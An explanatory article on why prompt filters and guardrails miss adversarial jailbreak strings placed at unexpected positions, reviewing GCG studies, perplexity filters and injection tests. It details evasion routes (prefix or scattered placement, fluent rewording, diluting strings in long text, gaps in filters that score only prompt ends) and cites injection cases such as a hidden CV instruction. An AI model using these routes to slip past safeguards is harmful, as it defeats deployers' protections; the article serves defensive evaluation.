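# Why prompt filters miss adversarial text in unexpected positions and layouts

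## What do prompt filters look for, and what do they assume about an attack?

A prompt filter is a program that inspects the text going into a language model and lets it through, blocks it or alters it. Companies put filters in front of chatbots and other applications because a model's training against harmful requests sometimes fails. Designers base these filters on known attacks. The best-known are a harmful request in plain words, a run of gibberish after the request, and a stray instruction inside a web page. A filter that relies on an attack taking one of these forms can miss the same attack in another form.

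Prompt filters are one kind of guardrail, a class of safeguards that may also examine the model's internal workings or its reply. The survey *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail as a checkpoint that either allows or blocks. If it blocks, the system sends the user a stock refusal instead of the model's reply. An attacker therefore has to get past both the guardrail and the model's own training.

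### How a prompt reaches the model

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. *Chat templates*, a developer guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, stresses that a chat model still just continues one sequence of tokens, even though a chat looks like an exchange between speakers.

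The chat template structures that sequence with a fixed arrangement of special tokens, which mark the text as belonging to the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Markers vary between models, including two chat models built from the same base, Mistral-7B. According to Hugging Face, either of the two would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A model's behaviour therefore depends on the markers around a request as well as on its words.

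After its first training on internet text, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on example answers and reward the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes both steps as ways to curb harmful outputs, but warns that attackers can target these protections after training. The model learns a tendency to decline certain requests, which an unusual input can weaken.

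### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is usually the person typing. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the application's or the user's instructions. It is indirect when it is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a hypothetical example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Nothing in that line is dangerous in itself, so a filter that looks for dangerous topics would miss it.

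People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained, and the two do overlap. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, and also describes an attacker injecting a jailbreak to override a system prompt. Both attacks exploit the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Programmers eventually brought an older attack, SQL injection, under control by keeping instructions and data apart in databases. A language model has no such boundary, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. In August 2026, the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*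 (2026).

### GCG and the habit of attacking at the end

Much of the research on filters developed around one jailbreak method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses an automated search to adjust a short string next to a harmful request until the model is likely to begin a compliant reply. The search needs access to a model's internals, but the finished string sometimes works on other models too. These adversarial strings are usually unreadable.

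Researchers put the adversarial string after the request by convention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) point out in *Beyond Suffixes* that later studies kept this habit and implicitly treated the end as the best place. Researchers working on defences adopted it too. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used a 20-token GCG suffix as the test case in their early comparison of simple defences, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

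Take a harmful request, written here as [REQUEST], and an adversarial string, written as [STRING]. The string can stand in four placements relative to the request:

| Placement | Contents of the user's turn |
|---|---|
| Prefix | [STRING] [REQUEST] |
| Infix | [REQUEST, first part] [STRING] [REQUEST, second part] |
| Suffix | [REQUEST] [STRING] |
| Dispersed | [STRING, part 1] [REQUEST, first part] [STRING, part 2] [REQUEST, second part] [STRING, part 3] |

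All four sit inside the user's turn, which the template surrounds with its own tokens. Even a suffix is often not the last thing the model processes, because the marker that opens the assistant's turn follows it.

### What each family of defence reads

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another survey, covers 272 studies and sorts detectors by whether they examine the input, the model's internal state or the output. To study placement, it helps to divide the input defences further by the signal each one uses, which gives five families.

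**Perplexity filters** look for improbable text, such as gibberish. They use a language model to measure how surprising a prompt is, and flag anything above a threshold. Jain and colleagues tried one version that averages over the whole prompt and another that scores it in short chunks, or windows. Across five models from 2023, almost no GCG suffix got past the first version and none got past the second. These filters assume little about where the odd tokens sit, as long as they make up enough of the prompt, or of one window, to raise its score. They assume much more about the attack's style, and Wang and colleagues consider the method limited to GCG-type attacks, which use unreadable strings.

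Some defences erase or scramble parts of the prompt, because optimised strings tend to stop working when altered, while ordinary requests still work. Erase-and-check deletes tokens and runs a safety classifier on what remains. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, collects the model's reply to each and takes a vote. Other defences paraphrase the prompt, aiming to preserve [REQUEST] but not [STRING]. Erasing assumes that [STRING] is in a part of the prompt that will be deleted, while scrambling assumes that the changes will damage enough of [STRING] wherever it is.

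**The meaning of the request.** A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Llama Guard also assigns unsafe text to a category of harm. An intent classifier is a guard model that classifies text by the request it contains. SelfDefend, for example, first summarises the intention behind a prompt and then decides whether it is a jailbreak. In principle, such a classifier can ignore [STRING] and detect [REQUEST]. This approach assumes that the classifier processes the whole prompt and recognises the request equally well wherever it appears.

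A guard model can fail because a prompt is too long. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, note in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that many guardrails have a length limit, for example 4,096 tokens. To test this, they wrote long prompts with the critical instructions buried deep or scattered. Keyword lists are a cruder filter that searches every position but matches only the listed words. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can always rephrase. Prompt injection detectors look for an instruction that does not belong. If a detector's training examples always had the injection in the same part of a document, it may have learned to look for that position as well as the attack itself.

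**The model's internal state.** As a model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer, which make up its internal state. JBShield looks for differences between the internal states produced by jailbreaks and harmless prompts. GradSafe uses gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely, and compares them with a reference pattern from unsafe prompts. Both methods assume that an attack, wherever it is placed, leaves a trace at the layers and tokens they examine. Methods like these need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an online interface generally cannot use them.

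A successful jailbreak ends in a harmful reply whatever the prompt looked like, so some filters check the reply. Self Defense uses a language model to judge whether the reply is harmful, and Llama Guard can judge the prompt and reply together. A check on the reply alone depends on the harm being visible there, but not on where [STRING] appeared. The user has to wait for both the reply and the check. Hong and colleagues observe that when the model can send emails or run code, an output check cannot undo an action the system has already taken.

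The families overlap. SmoothLLM alters the input, but its decision depends on the model's replies, so Wang and colleagues classify it as an output check.

### Three numbers for judging a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated method. If a tester sends 100 attacks, the filter blocks 70, the model refuses 18, and the remaining 12 produce a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 12%. Wang and colleagues also report the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, which would be 30% in this example. A test of a filter alone can measure only this second figure. The two are easy to confuse when different studies report different ones.

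An attack's measured success rate depends partly on how the replies are judged. Eddoubi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each reply was a success, while other researchers only check whether the reply opens with a stock refusal. Hong and colleagues treat every success rate as depending on the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge together. When they rejudged the same replies using a different description of the harmful behaviour, the measured rate changed.

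They also found that an attack's success rate can be low because some of the rewritten requests are too hard for the model to understand. On the five models they tested with access to the internals, 20.3% of cases drew a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the rewritten one. The figure was 4.2% on the six models they tested only by sending prompts and reading the replies. An attack that fails in a new placement might also have confused the model, rather than been stopped by a defence.

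The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter averaged about 6% when it scored whole prompts and about 9% when it scored them in windows. They thought it untenable to turn away one harmless user in ten and suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence.

Most detectors give each input a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter acts. AUROC measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A threshold of 0.65 flags none of the harmless prompts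 but misses one of the three attacks. A filter with a respectable AUROC can therefore still miss many attacks at any false-positive rate its users would accept.

### Moving, rewording and changing the layout

An attacker can change [REQUEST] [STRING] in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Moving the adversarial string, for example from suffix to prefix, changes only its position. This can defeat any defence that depends on where the string appears, such as one that erases tokens only from the end of the prompt or a classifier trained only on adversarial suffixes. It affects a perplexity filter much less, since the prompt still contains the same odd tokens.

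Making the string fluent replaces gibberish with readable text in the same position. This mainly weakens perplexity filters, which look for gibberish. In 2023 it was hard to do with GCG. When Jain and colleagues made the search favour fluent text, the strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but they worked about as poorly as no string at all, and only 20% passed the windowed filter. Other methods avoid this difficulty. AutoDAN, which Wang and colleagues describe, uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable jailbreak prompts. Fluency alone has less effect on an intent classifier, which doesn't rely on gibberish to detect an attack, but wording that disguises [REQUEST] can weaken it.

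An attacker can change the layout without changing the request or its wording, by altering the structure around them, such as the markers of the chat template or the format in which the model has to answer. Hong and colleagues list code blocks, tables and tags among the answer formats that attackers exploit, and attribute the attacks' success to safety training that generalizes poorly to rare formats. The weak point here is often the model's refusal rather than the filter. A filter that receives only the user's words, before the software wraps them in the template, cannot detect a change in the template.

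A real attack or a careless experiment may combine all three. If a tester replaces a gibberish suffix with a fluent prefix and the perplexity filter misses it, the cause is probably the fluency, but the tester could easily mistake the result for evidence about position.

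## Does an adversarial string have to come at the end of the prompt?

An adversarial string can also work at the front of a prompt, and on some models it works better there. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by changing only the position of GCG strings in the prompt.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test collection, and five open chat models of about seven billion parameters each. For each request and model, they ran the GCG search twice, once with the string before the request and once with it after. They then tested every resulting string in both positions. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so a repeated prompt should produce the same reply. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance with the request, counted as a success.

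The table gives the attack success rates when the researchers used each string on the model they made it for. "Either place" means the string worked before the request, after it, or both.

| Model | String made for the front, tested in front | Same string, either place | String made for the end, tested at the end | Same string, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
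| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth columns, where each string had one try in the position it was made for. Qwen was more vulnerable to prefixes and Mistral to suffixes. Mistral's 23-point gap is far larger than chance would normally produce with 100 requests. Qwen's 15-point gap is less certain, and the differences on the other three models could be noise. Still, a tester who tried only suffixes on Qwen would have recorded 45%, while the same search for prefixes reached 60%.

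### Two places or two tries?

Eddoubi and colleagues put more weight on the "either place" figures. Their largest gain came from strings made on one model and used on another. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when they stayed at the end, and for 73% when a success in either place counted.

However, testing both places gives the attacker two tries, which would help even if position made no difference. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much repeated tries can distort a comparison. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% after 392 tries. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model and sampled 50 replies to each, with the sampling set to be very random. For 83%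 of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries but with a different judge.

Eddoubi and colleagues ran no control with two attempts at the same position. Under greedy decoding, sending the same prompt again would produce the same output, so a fair control would need a second string for that position, found by a new search. If each of two suffixes works 24% of the time, the chance that at least one works is at most 1 − 0.76², or about 42%. That figure assumes all requests are equally vulnerable. If some are easier than others, the second suffix will tend to succeed on the same requests as the first, and the total will be lower.

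The observed 73% is well above that ceiling, and the same is true of the other suffixes transferred to Vicuna:

| Model the string was made on | Suffix string, at the end | Ceiling for two tries at the end | Suffix string, either place | Prefix string, in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 25% | 44% | 61% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15% | 28% | 52% | 48% |
| Mistral | 19% | 34% | 63% | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 42% | 73% | 54% |

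For the Llama strings, 49 of the 100 requests failed with the string at the end but succeeded with it in front. Putting the string in front therefore worked at least 49% of the time, about twice as often as putting it at the end, a difference that having a second try cannot explain.

Having two tries could explain most of the other gains. The success rate of Mistral's own prefixes rose from 71% to 80%, below the 92% ceiling for two tries. Vicuna's rose from 83% to 99%, passing its 97% ceiling by only two requests. On Qwen and Llama 2, moving a string added one success in 100, so a string that failed in its intended place almost never worked in the other one.

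The strong result therefore applies only to Vicuna, attacked with strings made on other models. Even there, it is unclear how much the strings contributed. Prefixes from four different models all succeeded on Vicuna about half the time, and suffixes moved to the front succeeded about as often. Almost any odd text before a request may stop Vicuna from refusing. The researchers didn't test random strings or the requests with no string added, and both tests would be needed to find out.

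Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, came close to running that control. They inserted random characters at the front, at the end or at a random point in 450 harmful requests, and gave each request 25 tries. They also changed single characters throughout the request. Across Mistral, Zephyr and Vicuna, random changes raised success by up to roughly 11 to 20 points, and scattered changes usually raised it much more than an inserted string did. Those gains are far smaller than 49 points, which suggests that the optimised strings contributed something. But the requests came from a different collection, and the inserted strings were only 10 characters long for a 200-character request, so longer nonsense might do more.

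The automated judge is another possible source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that unreadable strings can produce confused replies, which judges sometimes misclassify as harmful. If that happens more often when the string comes first, that position will look more dangerous than it is. In one success that Eddoubi and colleagues reproduce, the reply opens with a question about what a phrase in the string means, then revises the harmful plan. Eddoubi and colleagues counted only the top score as a success, which probably removed many false successes, but they did not report the judge's accuracy for each placement.

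All five models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 and this version of Vicuna date from 2023, and Vega and colleagues class the Mistral and Vicuna families as having had no explicit safety training. The effect of size on vulnerability varies. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found the larger ones steadily harder to attack. Among classifiers without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack, and on a spam task one model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size. These comparisons used suffixes, so they don't show whether the best placement changes as models grow.

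### Why the end can be powerful

A chat model's design gives an adversarial suffix two advantages. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, into each token's internal state. The first advantage is that a suffix comes after the whole request, so its internal states can carry information about all of the request. The second is that it comes immediately before the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the last of those template tokens.

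Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced GCG's effect to this second advantage, the flow of information from the suffix into the final template tokens. Suffixes that dominated this flow more strongly were more universal, meaning that a single string worked on many different requests. Intervening against this mechanism at least halved the attack's success and did little damage to the model's ordinary usefulness.

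*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers a possible reason for this dominance. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than other tokens do. Punctuation and the start-of-text marker are common examples, and tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Strengthening the influence of these tokens raised attack success by up to 276%, while weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The sinks appear to work by weakening the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal state associated with declining a request.

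Both studies changed the mechanism and found that the success rate changed too, which is better evidence than a correlation. But they studied suffixes, so they explain how a string at the end can work without showing that a string elsewhere can't. A prefix can also affect the template tokens directly, because attention extends back over the whole prompt. It can affect them indirectly by changing how the model represents the request, since every token of the request comes after the prefix.

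### Attention can hide a prefix

If successful adversarial strings always attracted unusual attention, a defender could look for that. Eddoubi and colleagues tested whether this works for prefixes. In successful attacks, they measured the attention from the compliant reply that GCG aims for back to the adversarial string. Each layer's score is the average attention weight over all pairs of reply and string tokens, so a 20-token string and a 10-token reply give an average of 200 weights. They calculated the same score for the request and compared it with the string's score.

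The later layers attended more to the adversarial string than to the request when the string was a suffix, as earlier research had found. When it was a prefix, most layers attended more to the request, even though the jailbreak had succeeded. This held for all five models. A detector that looks for high attention to the string in the middle and later layers could therefore flag a suffix and miss an equally harmful prefix.

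Including the early layers helped somewhat, because they gave more attention to the prefix, but did not solve the problem in every case, possibly because the score counts only direct attention. If a prefix changes the representation of the request early on, and the reply then draws on the request, the score attributes the whole effect to the request. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest supplementing attention with other internal measures, such as the refusal direction.

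### A classifier for which the end is much the worst place

He, Lin and colleagues reported a very different pattern in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026). They attacked a sentiment classifier they had built by training the small open model Pythia-1.4B to label film reviews as positive or negative. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel a review that it had labelled correctly, so the test didn't involve refusals. The result still matters for prompt filters because many of them are classifiers built from language models.

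The researchers placed ten GCG tokens at the front of a review, at a point 90% of the way through, or at the end. They did this for the original classifier and for one that they had trained to resist attacks:

| Placement | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 97% | 26% |
| Infix, 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% |
| Prefix | 26% | 24% |

He and colleagues attribute the results in the middle column to the classifier's readout, which computes the label from the internal state of the last token. A suffix includes that token and so changes its state directly, while a string earlier in the prompt can affect that state only through attention.

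Attention gives the last token a weighted sum, *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ, where each *v* is the information from one token and each *a* is that token's weight. The weights add up to 1. If an attacker changes the information from token *i* by *d*, the sum changes by *aᵢd*, plus any effect from shifts in the weights. In a long review, ten tokens at the front may carry very little of the total weight.

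That account fits the film reviews but doesn't hold in general. A chat model also begins its reply from the last token of the prompt, yet Qwen was more vulnerable to prefixes than to suffixes. Length may explain part of the difference. The reviews ran from 100 tokens up to a cut-off of 512, whereas a typical AdvBench request is a single sentence, so even a prefix is close to the end. The chat template also puts tokens between a suffix and the readout, which removes some of the suffix's advantage. A chat model may also have to determine how to treat a request before it replies, and a prefix can influence that process from the start. Testing long requests on a chat model would help separate these explanations.

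The strength of the attack also matters. He and colleagues ran GCG for only ten rounds, and Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly as an attacker uses more computing power, so a longer search might raise the 26% for prefixes. Even random ten-token suffixes fooled the same undefended classifier on 73% of reviews when the attacker could try up to 500 per review. The researchers tested random strings only as suffixes.

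### What training at the end did elsewhere

The defence in the right-hand column, LAT-ReFT, is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Searching for adversarial text at every training step takes a lot of computation, so He et al. instead disturbed the classifier's internal states directly and trained a small correction to undo the disturbance, leaving the original model unchanged. They applied both the disturbance and the correction to a window of tokens at the end of the input.

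Widening the correction window from the last token to the last 20 reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes from 61% to 26%. Correcting only the last token is less effective because, even if that token is restored perfectly, the weighted sum at the next layer still adds altered information to it from the other nine tokens of the string. He and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining disturbance when the window covers every attacked token and the correction is accurate at each of them, so the proof does not extend to a string outside the window.

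They still expected a window near the readout to help against strings placed earlier, because it can correct some of the effects that reach the end. The infix result supports this, with attack success falling from 58% to 34%. But this infix was never far from the end. Only about 20 tokens follow it in a 200-token review, and in a shorter one the string may lie partly inside the window.

For prefixes, the fall from 26% to 24% is too small to show any benefit. The original classifier already resisted most of them. The training reduced vulnerability by 71 points at the end of the prompt but by only two at the front. The right-hand column alone doesn't show this difference, and could make the training seem almost as protective at the front as at the end.

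The training may also have changed which placement is most dangerous. Before it, suffixes had by far the highest rate. Afterwards infixes had the highest, at 34% compared with 26% for suffixes, although with about 100 reviews the difference could be chance. A team that retested only suffixes would have missed the higher rate for infixes.

### What one placement can establish

No single placement was best across these results. The best position differed between chat models given the same requests, and between chat models and a film-review classifier. It also varies from prompt to prompt. When *SlotGCG* (2026) scanned the insertion points in 50 prompts, the suffix position was never the best one. Even when the string is fixed at the end, success depends on the combination of string, request and model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*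 (2025) found that a suffix transfers better the further it pushes a model's internal state away from the refusal direction. On some models, the request's own alignment with that direction also mattered strongly.

A test at one placement gives a lower bound on risk, provided the judge is accurate, because an attacker who can choose among placements can always use the best one. For Qwen, the bound is 45% from a suffix test and 60% from a prefix test. For Mistral, it is 94% from a suffix test and 71% from a prefix test. How far the true risk lies above the higher figure depends on how often a second placement succeeds where the first failed. To measure that fairly, a tester has to allow the same number of tries in one place as across several.

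## What does a perplexity filter measure, and does position matter to it?

A perplexity filter measures how badly a language model predicts a text, not whether the text is harmful. The calculation does not refer to the start or end of a prompt, but position still matters because the designer chooses which tokens to average. Some choices leave part of the prompt unscored, and others average a short adversarial string with so much ordinary text that the result barely changes.

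### From probabilities to a score

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that actually follows is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has about 9.

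Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If *h*(*i*) is the surprisal of token *i*, given all the tokens before it, then a text of *t* tokens has

PPL = exp[ (*h*(1) + *h*(2) + … + *h*(*t*)) / *t* ]

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

A windowed filter applies the same formula to short stretches of the prompt and keeps the highest result. For windows of *W* tokens, where *s* is the first token of a window, the score is

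MaxPPL = the maximum, over every *s*, of exp[ (*h*(*s*) + *h*(*s*+1) + … + *h*(*s*+*W*−1)) / *W* ]

In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) slide a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time, whereas Jain and colleagues had cut the prompt into separate ten-token chunks. A ten-token string always fills one of the sliding windows exactly, but it can fall half in one chunk and half in the next, with ordinary text filling the rest of each. With separate chunks, a string needs at least 19 tokens to be sure of filling one.

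### What happened with GCG strings

In 2023, GCG strings were easy to detect by their perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack was above 200. The prompts they discarded still ended in the search's starting text, a row of exclamation marks, and scored below 18. Repetition is easy to predict, so text can look bizarre to a person and still have very low perplexity.

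Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found that some ordinary prompts, many of them very short, had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. They therefore trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. It caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks because their perplexity resembled that of ordinary text.

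Jain and colleagues instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, without any added string. The filter therefore passed all of these requests, and it caught nearly all prompts with ordinary GCG suffixes only because of the added string.

When they made the search favour fluent text, they also tried shortening the string. With the same mild pressure towards fluency in each case, ten-token strings did better than longer or shorter ones:

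| Length of string | Attack success rate with no filter | Share passing the ten-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

Jain and colleagues did not report how often a string both passed the filter and changed the model's reply. For ten-token strings, the rate can't have been above 32%.

### The same string in different places

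Suppose every ordinary token has a negative log-probability of 3 nats and every token of a 20-token adversarial string has one of 9. Ordinary text then has a perplexity of about 20, and the string on its own has a perplexity of about 8,100. If the string follows a request of 20 ordinary tokens, the average is 6 nats and the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 403. If the request has 180 ordinary tokens instead, the average drops to 3.6 nats and the perplexity to about 37.

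The table compares three filters. One averages the whole prompt, one takes the highest ten-token window, and one scores only the last 20 tokens.

| Prompt | Whole prompt | Highest window | Last 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens, string at the end | 403 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 180 ordinary tokens, string at the end | 37 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 180 ordinary tokens, string in front or in the middle | 37 | 8,100 | 20 |
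| 180 ordinary tokens, string spread evenly | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The window filter gives the same score wherever the string sits, as long as the string stays in one piece. The filter on the last 20 tokens misses the string if it moves to the front or the middle, because the prompt then scores the same as harmless text. The order of the tokens doesn't affect the average over a whole prompt, but a long document dilutes the string, so an attack that stands out in a one-line request can go unnoticed in a page of text.

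Spreading the string evenly defeats the window filter in this example, because every window then holds nine ordinary tokens and one string token. Spreading hides the string much less in a short request, where, if the 20 string tokens alternate with 20 ordinary ones, every window still scores about 403. This may help explain why a perplexity filter stopped every SlotGCG attack, even though that method doesn't confine its tokens to the end of the prompt.

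The example also ignores that an odd token makes the tokens after it harder to predict. Suppose each scattered token raised the surprisal of the next two ordinary tokens from 3 nats to 6. Each window in the last row would then score about 67 instead of 37. The effect runs only forwards, since a token's probability depends only on the text before it. A string before the request can therefore raise the request's surprisal, but a string after it cannot. So even a filter that scans every window may give slightly different scores when the string moves, though the difference should be small compared with the gap between 20 and 8,100.

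Dilution also appears in real data. The LessWrong post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* repeated Alon and Kamfonas's analysis with GCG prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens. At around 1,000 tokens, prompts with the adversarial string became hard to distinguish from the same prompts without it. The post also reproduced the scores of the shorter attacks with a simple weighted average, treating each prompt as about 15 tokens with a perplexity of 10 followed by 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. By this estimate, a typical attack scores about 1,700. The score would fall below 1,000 if the request were longer than about 20 tokens. With a 1,000-token request, it would be about 12, compared with 10 for the request alone.

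This casts doubt on Alon and Kamfonas's classifier. Their GCG prompts were all short requests plus strings of similar length, so length and perplexity together identified them well. A longer request would change both features, and the classifier was not trained on such attacks.

Some filters in use score only certain positions. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for part of its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a check that calculates perplexity separately for the beginning and end of a prompt of more than 20 words. That covers prefixes and suffixes, but a string in the middle of a long prompt could go unscored. NVIDIA reports that the check detected 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks, but NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed 49 detections. The figure therefore doesn't predict performance on new strings or placements.

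A designer can also reduce dilution by scoring only the untrusted part of a prompt. In Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection, Shi, Lin and colleagues calculated perplexity only for the retrieved email, which the attacker could control, so the system prompt and earlier conversation could not lower the score (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). A long email could still dilute a short adversarial string, so this kind of filter also needs to score the email in windows.

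### Fluent attacks are a larger problem

Scanning every position doesn't help if the attack is no more surprising than ordinary writing. Shi and colleagues tested injections meant to make Gemini 1.5 send a user's passport number to an attacker. One search method, Beam Search, produced unreadable tokens. The other two, Actor Critic and TAP, wrote instructions in natural language. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, a perplexity filter detected 75% of the unreadable injections against the smaller Gemini model and 69% against the larger one. It detected none of the readable injections against either model.

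On Gemini 2.0, the researchers took the injection from each search method that did best with the filter in place and measured how often it worked, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. The readable ones succeeded in 65% and 99.8% of test cases, and the best unreadable one in 98%, although the filter had caught most unreadable strings in the earlier test. The two results are compatible because a filter that catches three strings in four still misses the fourth, and an attacker who finds that string can reuse it.

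Attacks designed against the filtered version of Gemini 2.0 succeeded in 62% to 75% of cases, depending on the method. For two of the three methods, this was lower than the success rate of attacks designed without taking the filter into account. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give the search a poor signal while remaining just as vulnerable to a string found elsewhere. The lower rates are therefore weak evidence that the filter protects the model.

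Mura and colleagues found the same divide on a range of open models. Their sliding-window filter stopped almost every attack that used optimised strings or long templates, but let through most attacks that only reworded the request in fluent language.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a harder test in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected 1,012 attacks that end in an optimised suffix, most of them from methods that aim for readable text, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of attacks from three of those methods. On six open models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as chance. This shows that a single threshold is useless where harmless users write text as surprising as the attacks. But the matching made the result almost inevitable, so it doesn't show how well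 the filter would work on everyday traffic.

Using windows recovered much of the lost detection performance, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.91 at each model's best window length. The 200 GCG suffixes in the collection probably helped, since they are easier to detect than fluent ones. The best length varied from one to 15 tokens across models, and 20-token windows did consistently worse because they mixed more of the request into the average. Yet Shi and colleagues got their best results on Gemini with 20-token windows, and Jain and colleagues got theirs with ten-token windows. A designer who doesn't know how long the adversarial string will be can't choose one ideal window length in advance.

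Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried to avoid the choice by keeping a running total. Before each token, their detector calculates the model's entropy, which is the expected surprisal of the next token. It subtracts the typical entropy in the system prompt, adds the result to the total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, so a long run of slightly unusual tokens can trigger it even if no single window stands out. This raised the AUROC on four of the six models, made no difference on one and lowered it on one.

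Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried the running total with surprisal in place of entropy on one of the Llama 2 models, and the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92. In the worked example above, such a total could even detect a scattered string. If the detector counts each token's excess over 3 nats, the 20 string tokens add 6 nats each and the total reaches 120, whether they are together or far apart. In real text, the surprisal of ordinary tokens varies widely, so the total can also climb during a long harmless prompt. They tested only suffixes and leave prefixes and indirect prompt injection to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the advantage holds for other placements.

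### Harmless text that looks strange

Perplexity also produces false alarms, because plenty of harmless text is hard to predict. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Doubling the final letter raises it to 1,045, above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2 for scoring. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

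Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores for single words and short phrases, especially those with foreign words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Shi and colleagues add web addresses to the list and doubt that one threshold and one window length will suit every topic. NVIDIA warns that its check is for English only and produces significantly more false positives on other languages and code. A filter tuned on English questions could therefore block prompts from programmers and people writing in other languages far more often than its average false-positive rate suggests.

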